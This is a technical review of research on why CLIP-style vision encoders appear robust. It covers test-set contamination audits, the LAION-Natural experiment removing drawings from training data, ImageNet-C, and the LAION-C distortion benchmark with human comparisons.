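The number of concepts an encoder represents follows a different pattern. To count them, Crabbé and colleagues used 63,305 images labeled with 1,197 concepts, such as "flower", "pink" and "metal". They took the main directions that the classifier uses in the space of image vectors, and counted a concept as encoded if position along one of these directions reliably separated images with the concept from images without it.

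Robust zero-shot CLIP models encoded more concepts than fine-tuned models or models trained on labels. But two of the three ImageNet-Captions models also encoded many concepts, even though they weren't robust. (The third, whose captions included Flickr tags, encoded barely more than a label-trained ResNet-50.) Learning from text therefore seems to add concepts without adding robustness.

Outlier features could be useful in practice because finding them requires only ordinary ImageNet images. When Crabbé and colleagues moved gradually from a zero-shot model's weights to those of its fine-tuned version, the strength of the outliers closely followed effective robustness. But some robust models lack outlier features, so their absence doesn't rule out robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that large, varied training data produces both the outliers and the robustness.

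### Do the results hold for larger datasets?

Most of these controlled experiments used 15 million images or fewer, while current encoders train on billions. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over, because CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's models trained on 400 million. Feuer and colleagues are more doubtful, because in their experiments trends among low-accuracy models did not always continue at high accuracy once the training objective changed.

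The recent evidence from larger datasets comes from comparing published models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests CLIP models with several encoder sizes and training sets, including LAION and DataComp. Larger models were more accurate when objects were rotated or resized, but model size alone did not guarantee robustness. Models trained on more carefully selected data, such as DataComp-1B, relied less on the background. LR0.FM also found that models trained on DataComp-1B did better on very small images than models trained on the larger LAION-2B. Both results fit the view that the kind of data matters more than the amount, but neither study retrained the models while holding everything else fixed.

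## LAION-Natural: CLIP trained without drawings or paintings

Fang and colleagues traced most of CLIP's robustness to its training images, but they did not identify which property of those images produces it. CLIP may be robust because its training data contains the test images, or many pictures of the same kind. The drawings and paintings in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch came from the web, as did CLIP's training images.

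### Copies of test images

The simpler suspicion is that CLIP trained on copies of the test images. Radford and colleagues could have removed such copies before training, but only by deciding on every test set in advance. Instead, they searched for near-copies after training and found that these rarely mattered. Their estimate of how much the copies inflate a score is CLIP's accuracy on the full test set minus its accuracy on the images without a near-copy:

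inflation = share of copied images × (accuracy on copied images − accuracy on the others)

At the median, 2.2% of a test set's images also appeared in CLIP's training data, so even a 40-point advantage on those images would add only 0.9 points to overall accuracy. The largest inflation detected was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs called Birdsnap. Copies made up 12.1% of that set, which implies that CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on them than on the other images. Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap, at 21.5%, but an inflation of only 0.2 points. The captions of the copies often did not mention the place, so having seen the pictures in training helped CLIP little.

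The detector used in this check may miss copies, and nobody can search 400 million images by hand to find out how many. Copied images can also be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to whether CLIP trained on them. In Kinetics-700, a video dataset, many of the apparent copies were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the copies than on the rest.

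A newer audit, reported in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), found even less overlap. It searched three public web datasets for copies of 25,417 test images. A copy-detection model flagged 1,195 possible pairs, and manual inspection confirmed 15 copied images. Removing them changed average results by at most 0.02 points. Such audits require access to the training data, which developers of large vision-language models often keep private. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained open models on popular test sets and found that existing methods for detecting this either failed or gave inconsistent results.

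### Removing the closest matches

If a test image is a sketch of a lighthouse, training on a different lighthouse sketch in the same style and from the same angle may help nearly as much as training on a copy. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined this in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million image-text pairs.

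Near-copies were again uncommon. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1.0% of those in ImageNet-R and none of those in ObjectNet. ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 2.7% of its validation images, compared with 0.14% for LAION-400M, so copying alone would favour ImageNet-trained models on this reference test set.

Looser similarity, measured by the cosine similarity between image vectors from a CLIP encoder, was closely related to accuracy. A LAION-trained CLIP model classified about 35% of sketches correctly when nothing in LAION resembled them, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate. But a sketch with many lookalikes on the web is probably also typical and easy to recognise, so this correlation does not show that the lookalikes caused the higher accuracy.

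To test for a causal effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the lookalikes and trained CLIP again:

1. They removed duplicates within LAION-400M, which left about 200 million pairs, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.
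4. They trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model from scratch on what was left.

After step 3, the training data contained nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet does, at least by this measure of similarity.

| Lookalikes removed for | Images removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Sketch | R | A | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
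| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| All six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 58.6 | 44.4 |

Removing the lookalikes of ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. The line for ImageNet-trained models predicts only about 14% at this level of ImageNet accuracy, so the retrained CLIP kept about 85% of its lead over the prediction. Accuracy on the other four test sets hardly changed, partly because LAION had few images to remove for them. Close matches to individual test images explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy on sketches.

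### The drawings that remained

The 2023 experiment left most of LAION's drawings in place. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, step 3 removed very similar sketches of dogs, but less similar ones could stay, as could sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP could still learn from these how drawings generally depict objects. This is domain contamination, where the training data contains images of the same kind as the test images but no copies of them.

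Another result from the same study suggested that this broader similarity mattered. Deleting the 100 million images least similar to ImageNet-Sketch, half of the deduplicated dataset, slightly raised accuracy on that benchmark, from 48.6% to 50.2%. Deleting large numbers of the most similar images lowered accuracy much faster than deleting images at random. The researchers acknowledged that they had not removed whole domains. Doing so would require accurately identifying every sketch, and it was unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed object should count as one.

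*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later introduced such a method and applied it to the earlier data. After the lookalikes of all six test sets had been removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. In ImageNet's training set, the figure is 0.4%, or about 5,000 images. By this count, the earlier pruning had removed only about a quarter of LAION's clear renditions.

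### Telling photographs from renditions

The new method separates images mainly by texture. Natural images preserve fine texture, such as fur or wood grain, while renditions have flat or simplified texture. A photograph with a watermark or some blur still counts as natural if its fine texture remains visible. A cartoon figure on a plain wall is a rendition. Images are ambiguous if they combine elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand or a sculpture among real objects, or if they consist mostly of text.

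One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by these rules, starting from a rough classifier's suggestions. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93%. The team also labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets and found that several sets mixed natural images with renditions. Of the 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 859 were renditions, 119 were ambiguous and 22 were natural. In DomainNet's painting section, 101 were natural, and in its section of real photographs, 111 were renditions.

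Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images and chose one to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set each to a precision of 98%, meaning that 98% of the images it selected from a validation set were of the right kind. Because this setting was so strict, the first classifier found only 41% of the natural images in that set, and the second found 35% of the renditions.

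Applying the classifiers to the 200 million deduplicated LAION pairs produced two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The other 127 million images (64%) went into neither.

LAION-Natural is much cleaner than LAION, but it probably still contains some renditions. The natural-image classifier had 95% precision on a separate test set with equal numbers of natural, rendition and ambiguous images. Natural images make up more than a third of LAION, so the share of errors in LAION-Natural should be lower, perhaps 2% or 3%. LAION-Natural has 57 million images, so even 2% would be more than a million, though many of these may be ambiguous images rather than renditions.

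The researchers applied the same classifiers to the test sets, which left 15,847 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R and 34,564 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch. As in LAION, the strict setting removed many images that belonged along with the misplaced ones, so the cleaned sets contain the most obvious renditions.

### Accuracy without renditions

The main experiment compares ViT-B/32 CLIP models trained from scratch on equal amounts of data. The control model used a random sample of the deduplicated LAION data, of which about 8% to 14% are renditions. Two other models used LAION-Natural with 13 or 16 million of its images replaced by renditions.

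The natural test score in the table averages results on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs. The rendition score averages results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles.

| Training data (57 million pairs) | Natural, original sets (%) | Natural, cleaned sets (%) | Renditions, original sets (%) | Renditions, cleaned sets (%) |
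|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 39.7 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 39.0 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 38.6 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6 | 37.0 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

On the cleaned rendition sets, the model trained on natural images scores 17.8%, less than half of the control's 39.6%. On cleaned photographs it beats the control by 2.7 points, so it is not worse in general. Impurities in the original rendition sets made the loss look smaller. On those sets, the natural-image model scores 22.0%, which is 54% of the control's accuracy, compared with 45% on the cleaned sets.

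The replacement models give the clearest evidence that leaving renditions out of the training data lowers accuracy on them. Their training sets have the same number of images as LAION-Natural and include none of the ambiguous images the classifiers discarded. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on cleaned renditions by 23.0 points and lowered it on cleaned photographs by only 0.8 points.

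The researchers also trained pairs of models on 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. On most of the rendition sets, the natural-image model scored about 40% as high as its control, whatever the amount of data. The researchers expect the same at larger scales. The steady ratio over a fourteenfold range of data is good evidence for this, but OpenAI's CLIP trained on seven times as many image-text pairs as the largest training set in this study, and current encoders train on far more. All the CLIP models in this study also used the same small encoder.

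Effective robustness also fell on only some of the test sets. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the line for ImageNet-trained models than the other CLIP models were. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, they were as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data.

### How many renditions are enough?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportions of photographs and renditions, keeping the total fixed, to find the mixture with the best combined accuracy on both kinds of test image. The paper's main text gives the best range as one rendition for every one to three photographs, but a figure caption gives one to three renditions for every photograph. A one-to-one mixture falls within both ranges. The supply of renditions also limited this experiment, because LAION-Rendition has only 16 million images.

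A second series of training sets kept the number of photographs fixed and added increasing numbers of renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings and paintings. CLIP therefore learns something from photographs that helps it with renditions, although adding one rendition helps much more than adding one photograph. Renditions also improved accuracy on photographs slightly, but the benefit soon levelled off.

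These results are more encouraging for developers than the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found when they mixed whole web sources. Adding a modest share of drawings greatly improves accuracy on drawings, with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs. The experiments report average accuracy over several test sets, so they don't rule out larger losses on particular kinds of photograph.

### Is the generalisation an illusion?

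Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to unfamiliar domains. Their experiments strongly support part of this claim. CLIP had trained on millions of drawings and paintings, and it loses more than half of its accuracy on such images when trained without them. Its high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were therefore not evidence that it could handle styles it had not trained on, although many researchers had treated them that way.

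"Merely" goes too far, because the model trained on natural images still gets 17.8% of the cleaned renditions right. Guessing would give about 0.3% on average, since the test sets have between 200 and 1,000 classes. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions that slipped through the filter. But the model also does better on renditions when it trains on more photographs, as one would expect if part of its skill carries over from them. This generalisation is real, but ImageNet-trained models have some of it too, so it is not an advantage of web-scale training.

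Removing every kind of rendition at once is also a severe test. A model that has never met a woodcut may well have met etchings and ink drawings. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* reports a controlled test of this milder case, using ImageNet-Captions and pictures from DomainNet. The test images were always sketches of the same classes:

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
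|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5 |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The same four styles, plus sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 36.9 |
| The same four styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles, with no sketches from DomainNet, raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points. This is about 43% of the gain from training on sketches of the tested classes. Varied training data can therefore produce some generalisation to a style it does not include.

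In the third row, adding sketches unexpectedly made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches. This is probably because the model learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen sketched, which were among the possible answers in the test. When the added sketches showed objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. This gave the model 70% of the full benefit without training on a sketch of any tested class.

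That last result suggests how the 2023 and 2024 findings fit together. CLIP needs some drawings in its training data, but they don't have to closely match the test image, because it can combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from drawings of other things. Classifying a new drawing after training on other drawings is ordinary generalisation, as when an ImageNet model classifies a new photograph, so calling it an illusion confuses generalisation with memorisation.

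This ability was weak for doodles. When half of the captions named the style, a model trained on DomainNet's doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of classes it had not seen drawn that way. Doodles and sketches are both line drawings, so it's hard to tell in advance which styles will help a model recognise others. These experiments used much less data than LAION-Natural, with base datasets of about 0.5 to 10 million images.

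The conclusion about renditions may not apply to other shifts. CLIP trained without renditions kept its effective robustness on ObjectNet, so drawings and paintings do not explain its accuracy on oddly placed objects. Web photographs of household objects at unusual angles might explain it, but the study did not remove them from the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect to find the same effect in other domains but leave testing this to future work.

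### What the discarded images may have contributed

The strict classifiers excluded 127 million images, fewer than half of which were ambiguous. At their ordinary settings, the classifiers label about 61% of the deduplicated LAION data as natural, 14% as renditions and 25% as ambiguous. By these estimates, the excluded images probably included about 65 million photographs, 12 million renditions that the classifiers could not identify with enough confidence, and 51 million ambiguous images.

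Some ambiguous images show a rendition in a natural setting, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane or of a lion tattooed on someone's arm. Their captions may name the object depicted, and they might help a model connect renditions with natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect such images to improve accuracy considerably and to reduce the number of training images needed. They expect images that belong to neither domain, such as pages of text, to add little.

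Results from the random LAION sample hint at the same thing. The sample contains roughly 4.5 to 8 million renditions, yet the model trained on it is within 1.2 points of the model trained with 13 million in accuracy on cleaned renditions. The ambiguous images may have compensated for the smaller number of renditions. Alternatively, the first few million renditions may provide most of the benefit, since going from 13 to 16 million added only 1.3 points. Training on natural and ambiguous images together, without clear renditions, would help separate these explanations.

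The filtering may also have changed which objects appear in each dataset. The researchers did not balance the classes, so LAION-Rendition could contain more pictures of some test classes than LAION-Natural does. Such an imbalance is unlikely to explain a 23-point gain on renditions, because swapping in renditions hardly changed accuracy on photographs.

### Does the explanation matter to a user?

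For someone sorting cartoons or scanned paintings, it hardly matters whether CLIP generalises from photographs or learned from other drawings. The pruning experiment indicates that CLIP's accuracy does not depend much on close matches to the test images, so it should carry over to new drawings of a similar kind. A developer training an encoder for such work should include renditions in the training data.

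The reason for CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch matters much more when CLIP is used on images that are rare on the web, such as pictures from a new type of sensor. Much of that accuracy depends on having trained on drawings, so it is weak evidence of how CLIP will perform on any domain its training data lacks. It would be some reason to trust CLIP there if it showed a general ability to cope with unfamiliar styles. CLIP had already failed on one such domain, handwritten digits.

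Fine-tuning does not reliably fill the gap either. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models fine-tuned on several styles and tested on another. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between each test image's vector and the text vector of its correct label. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on high-similarity images and could be almost zero on low-similarity ones. Every method they tested did poorly on the low-similarity images, and recent methods did no better on them than older ones. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise suggests that data truly new to the model needs different fine-tuning methods.

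The presence of similar pictures in the pretraining data was a weaker predictor of accuracy. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the nearest match to each test image and found that the similarity of the match only loosely predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. A picture may be in the training data with a caption that does not name the object, as with the holiday photographs in Country211 whose captions left out the country. A user therefore learns more from testing CLIP on a small labelled sample of the intended images than from checking whether its training data included similar ones.

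## LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends heavily on having trained on drawings. Accuracy on synthetic distortions may depend on training data in the same way, because the web also contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A model that recognises blurred photographs after training on millions of them may still fail on a distortion missing from its training data. To check this, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C*, a test set with six distortions they designed and expected to be rare online. They tested 58 models and 19 people on it.

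### ImageNet-C and its rule against training

Li and colleagues intended LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation images after 15 kinds of digital damage, each at five strengths:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise; and impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels.
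- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera moving quickly towards the object.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model on each corruption by adding up its error rates at the five strengths and dividing by AlexNet's sum. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores, multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 also has a much lower error rate on clean images (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). When they subtracted each model's clean error before dividing, the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet.

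Hendrycks and Dietterich, who created ImageNet-C, asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions but allowed any other training data. This rule was simple to follow in 2019, but it is hard to apply to web-scale training. They had chosen corruptions that are common in real pictures, so a web dataset will contain similar damage even if nobody adds it on purpose. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures resembling all four groups of corruptions.

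### CLIP had no special advantage on ImageNet-C

If exposure to damaged web pictures were enough, CLIP should do unusually well on ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that it did not. Their results compare zero-shot CLIP with standard ImageNet models of the same architecture:

| Accuracy (%) | Standard, ImageNet | Standard, ImageNet-C | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
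| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.2 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 40.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 60.1 | 68.4 | 43.9 |

CLIP is less accurate than the standard model on the corrupted images in every row, but it is also less accurate on the clean ones. Which model loses more depends on how the loss is measured. With ViT-B/16, CLIP keeps 64% of its accuracy and the standard model keeps 71%, but CLIP's odds of being right fall by a factor of 2.8 and the standard model's by 3.5. CLIP and standard models have similar effective robustness here, whereas CLIP has a large lead on ImageNet-R.

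JPEG compression is the most telling case because the web is full of JPEG files. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 still falls from 68.4% to 50.0% on compressed images, a larger drop than the standard model's (84.2% to 69.6%). Wang and colleagues suspect that synthetic distortions are missing from CLIP's training data, while Li and colleagues assume that web data includes them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, but both could be partly right, since mildly compressed pictures are very common online and pictures as badly damaged as those at the strongest levels of ImageNet-C are probably much rarer.

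Even mild damage lowers accuracy. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine common alterations over ranges meant to match everyday editing. The ImageNet accuracy of zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 68.4% to 59.0% with glass blur, 60.1% with poor focus and 65.1% with JPEG compression. A linear probe on the largest DINOv2 encoder fell from 86.6% to 82.9%, 82.2% and 84.6% respectively. The probe was trained on ImageNet labels, so this comparison can't show whether its smaller drops come from the encoder or the classifier.

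Liu and colleagues also measured how far an alteration moves an image's vector, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all the altered versions. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this radius grew. ViT-L/14's vectors moved more than those of the smaller ViT-B/16 under every alteration, so larger CLIP encoders are not necessarily more stable. Training ViT-L/14 on 20,000 images, without their labels, to give compressed and original images similar vectors made it more stable and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images.

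*LAION-C* reports that later models average close to or above 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and describes the benchmark as saturating. These scores are a good reason to want a harder test, but they don't establish that exposure to corrupted web images made ImageNet-C easy. The web-trained classifiers in the paper were also fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, and the best of them reach almost 90% on ImageNet. In the table above, a standard ViT-B/16 with 84.2% on ImageNet already gets 60.1% on ImageNet-C, so high scores from stronger classifiers are roughly what one would expect without any special robustness or memory of corrupted web images. Some of the paper's comparisons also use 16 broad classes instead of 1,000, which makes both ImageNet-C and LAION-C easier.

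### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C starts from 4,368 of ImageNet's validation photographs, 273 in each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat, chair, fruit and tool. Li and colleagues had excluded photographs that showed objects from two of the classes at once. They applied six distortions to each remaining photograph, each at five strengths, which gives 131,040 test images.

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
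- Glitched shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart. The strongest level shifts 20 regions by up to twice the image's width.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short, bent line segments, each in the average colour of its area.
- Geometric shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares over the picture, which cover 62% to 93% of the object.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other ImageNet photographs, which cover 66% to 92% of the object.
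- Luminance checkerboard divides the picture into a 14-by-14 grid and makes neighbouring cells alternately lighter and darker.

The mosaic and sticker distortions add misleading local detail, so a model has to use the whole picture. The glitched and vertical-line distortions destroy texture, geometric shapes hide parts of the object, and the checkerboard tests whether a model can adjust to local lighting. Li and colleagues set the strongest level so that the accuracy of either people or an ordinary ViT-B fell to chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes.

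The ordinary classifiers sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To convert their output into one of the 16 broad categories, the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over the ImageNet classes in each category and chose the category with the highest average. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general multimodal models from 2024, received the list of 16 categories and had to answer with one word. The researchers tested them on 48,000 of the images.

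### How unfamiliar are these distortions?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web training data than ImageNet-C is. One is that the LAION search easily found pictures with ImageNet-C's kinds of damage. The search confirms that such pictures exist but doesn't measure how common they are, and the paper reports no matching search for the new distortions. At least one of the new distortions resembles images already online. Li and colleagues took the idea for Glitched from a public program for making glitch effects, and people also make photo mosaics for fun.

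Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C is more likely than ImageNet-C to be unfamiliar to models because models find it harder. On versions of both test sets with the same 16 classes, models did well on ImageNet-C and varied widely on LAION-C. The researchers reason that if a model almost solves a test set, either it generalises very well or the images are familiar to it. But a picture can also be hard because the distortion has removed the object. A dog with stickers over 92% of it would be hard to recognise even for a model trained on many images with stickers. Li and colleagues also chose distortion strengths that would make models fail, so the low scores partly reflect that choice.

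Their most quantitative argument uses the Fréchet inception distance, usually called FID. A CLIP ViT-B encoder turns the images of both collections into vectors. The calculation then treats each collection as a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix C:

distance = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is 0 if the two collections have the same mean and covariance. Li and colleagues found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

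This is evidence that LAION-C looks less like a typical LAION image, but it doesn't show that similar images are absent from LAION. Suppose 1% of LAION-400M consisted of photo mosaics. A model would have trained on four million of them, but they would hardly change the dataset's average, and a test set made only of mosaics would still be far from it. LAION's millions of drawings are a real example of this problem. The paper also gives no distance for the undistorted photographs, so it is unclear how much of the 40 or the 70 comes from the distortions.

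A direct test would remove one kind of distortion from the training data and retrain the model, similar to the LAION-Natural experiment. None of the work described here does this. The new distortions are probably rarer online than JPEG compression or blur, but how rare they are is unknown.

### Training on the distortions

To check whether the images still contain enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-H on about 336,000 distorted images made from ImageNet's training set. The model had already been trained on LAION-2B and then on ImageNet's labels.

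| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| After | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 |

Accuracy on undistorted photographs of the 16 classes fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The gains were largest at the higher strengths. On the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those images contain nearly all the information needed to identify the object, but the original model could not use it. This is better evidence than the low scores alone that the distortions were unfamiliar to the original model. The evidence would be stronger with the same experiment on ImageNet-C for comparison, since training could also improve accuracy on familiar distortions.

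Not every image is solvable. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the strongest stickers only from 8.1% to 14.3%, and accuracy on the strongest mosaics reached 47.7%. The fine-tuned model may also rely on cues that no person would use. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to measure how much usable information remains in the distorted images, and they advise against fine-tuning on LAION-C to make models robust.

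The figures for stickers and geometric shapes need some caution because the paper's averages do not match its results at each distortion strength. Before fine-tuning, the five sticker scores average about 45%, but the reported average is 24.6%. The five shape scores average about 12%, but the reported average is 64.4%. After fine-tuning, the sticker scores average 61%, compared with a reported 67.4%. Fine-tuning improves scores whichever figures are used, but its benefit on stickers could be anywhere from 16 to 43 points.

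### Models against people

The 19 people were university students, tested in a darkened room. In each trial, they saw a distorted image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions so that they could not get used to the test ones, and earned a bonus for each block of images in which they did very well. Each person gave 600 answers, 300 for each of two distortions, for a total of 11,400.

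| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02, large | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
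| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The best people beat every model in the table on mosaics and roughly tie with the best model on glitched images. On vertical lines, the best model leads by three points overall, although people beat all the models at the strongest distortion level. On the other distortions, the best models lead by 18 points on stickers, 35 on the checkerboard and 41 on shapes. GPT-4o and Gemini both did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched images, but better than the best person on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. Both are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

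Li and colleagues describe these results as a "paradigm shift" from people outperforming models to the reverse. For the best classifiers, the gaps on three distortions are too large to be due to chance. But the comparison was unequal, because the people had 2.5 seconds and no practice with the distortions, while the classifiers had trained on over a million labelled ImageNet photographs from the same source as the test images. Each participant also saw only two distortions, so about six people attempted each one, and the "best person" score of 55.2% averages the top scores of different people.

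Li and colleagues suggest that some models may reach high accuracy on heavily covered images by using what remains of the background rather than the object itself. For example, a strip of water could indicate a boat. They also suggest that EVA benefits from its pretraining, in which it had to fill in hidden parts of images. No experiment has tested either explanation yet.

Web-scale pretraining alone does not seem to explain good scores on LAION-C. One ViT-B in the study was pretrained on LAION-2B and another only on ImageNet-21k, a labelled dataset larger than ImageNet, before both were fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their ImageNet accuracy is almost identical, at 85.4% and 85.5%, but the LAION model scored 36.4% on LAION-C and the ImageNet-21k model 47.1%. The LAION model uses wider patches, which may account for some of the difference. Training on web images makes models more robust on drawings,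 but this comparison shows no similar benefit on LAION-C.

LAION-C separates models that score similarly on ImageNet. ResNet-50 trails the giant EVA model by 8.6 points on ImageNet (81.2% against 89.8%) but by 47.6 points on LAION-C. LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models in partly the same way, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

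Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose a model is right on 67% of images and a person on 47%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 31.5% and both wrong on 17.5%, so they would be expected to agree on 49%. If they actually agree on 70% of the images, κ is (0.70 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.41.

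Across the models, Li and colleagues found values between 0 and about 0.45, similar to those of older models on other images. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that they use different strategies from people. Some of GPT-4o's written explanations fit this conclusion. When shown a mosaic of a fruit, it answered "butterfly" because many of the tiles contained butterflies. A person would be more likely to go by the overall shape.

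The κ values are harder to interpret than this conclusion implies. The researchers collected only one human answer per image, so they cannot calculate how consistent two people would be with each other. People often have to guess on badly distorted images, and two people who guess will not make the same mistakes either. In the invented example, κ could not exceed 0.61 even if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, because the model is right on 20% more of the images than the person. Mixing easy and hard images instead raises κ, because any two observers tend to be right on the easy ones and wrong on the hard ones. Without a comparison between people, values below 0.45 are only weak evidence that models and people see differently.

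### Photographs of screens and prints

Li and colleagues present LAION-C as a stand-in for unforeseeable distribution shifts, so it is difficult to validate. Its distortions include pictures made of stars or butterfly tiles, which no ordinary camera produces. Corruptions such as blur and noise are closer to what cameras produce, but Taori and colleagues had already found that robustness to them was only weakly related to robustness on new photographs.

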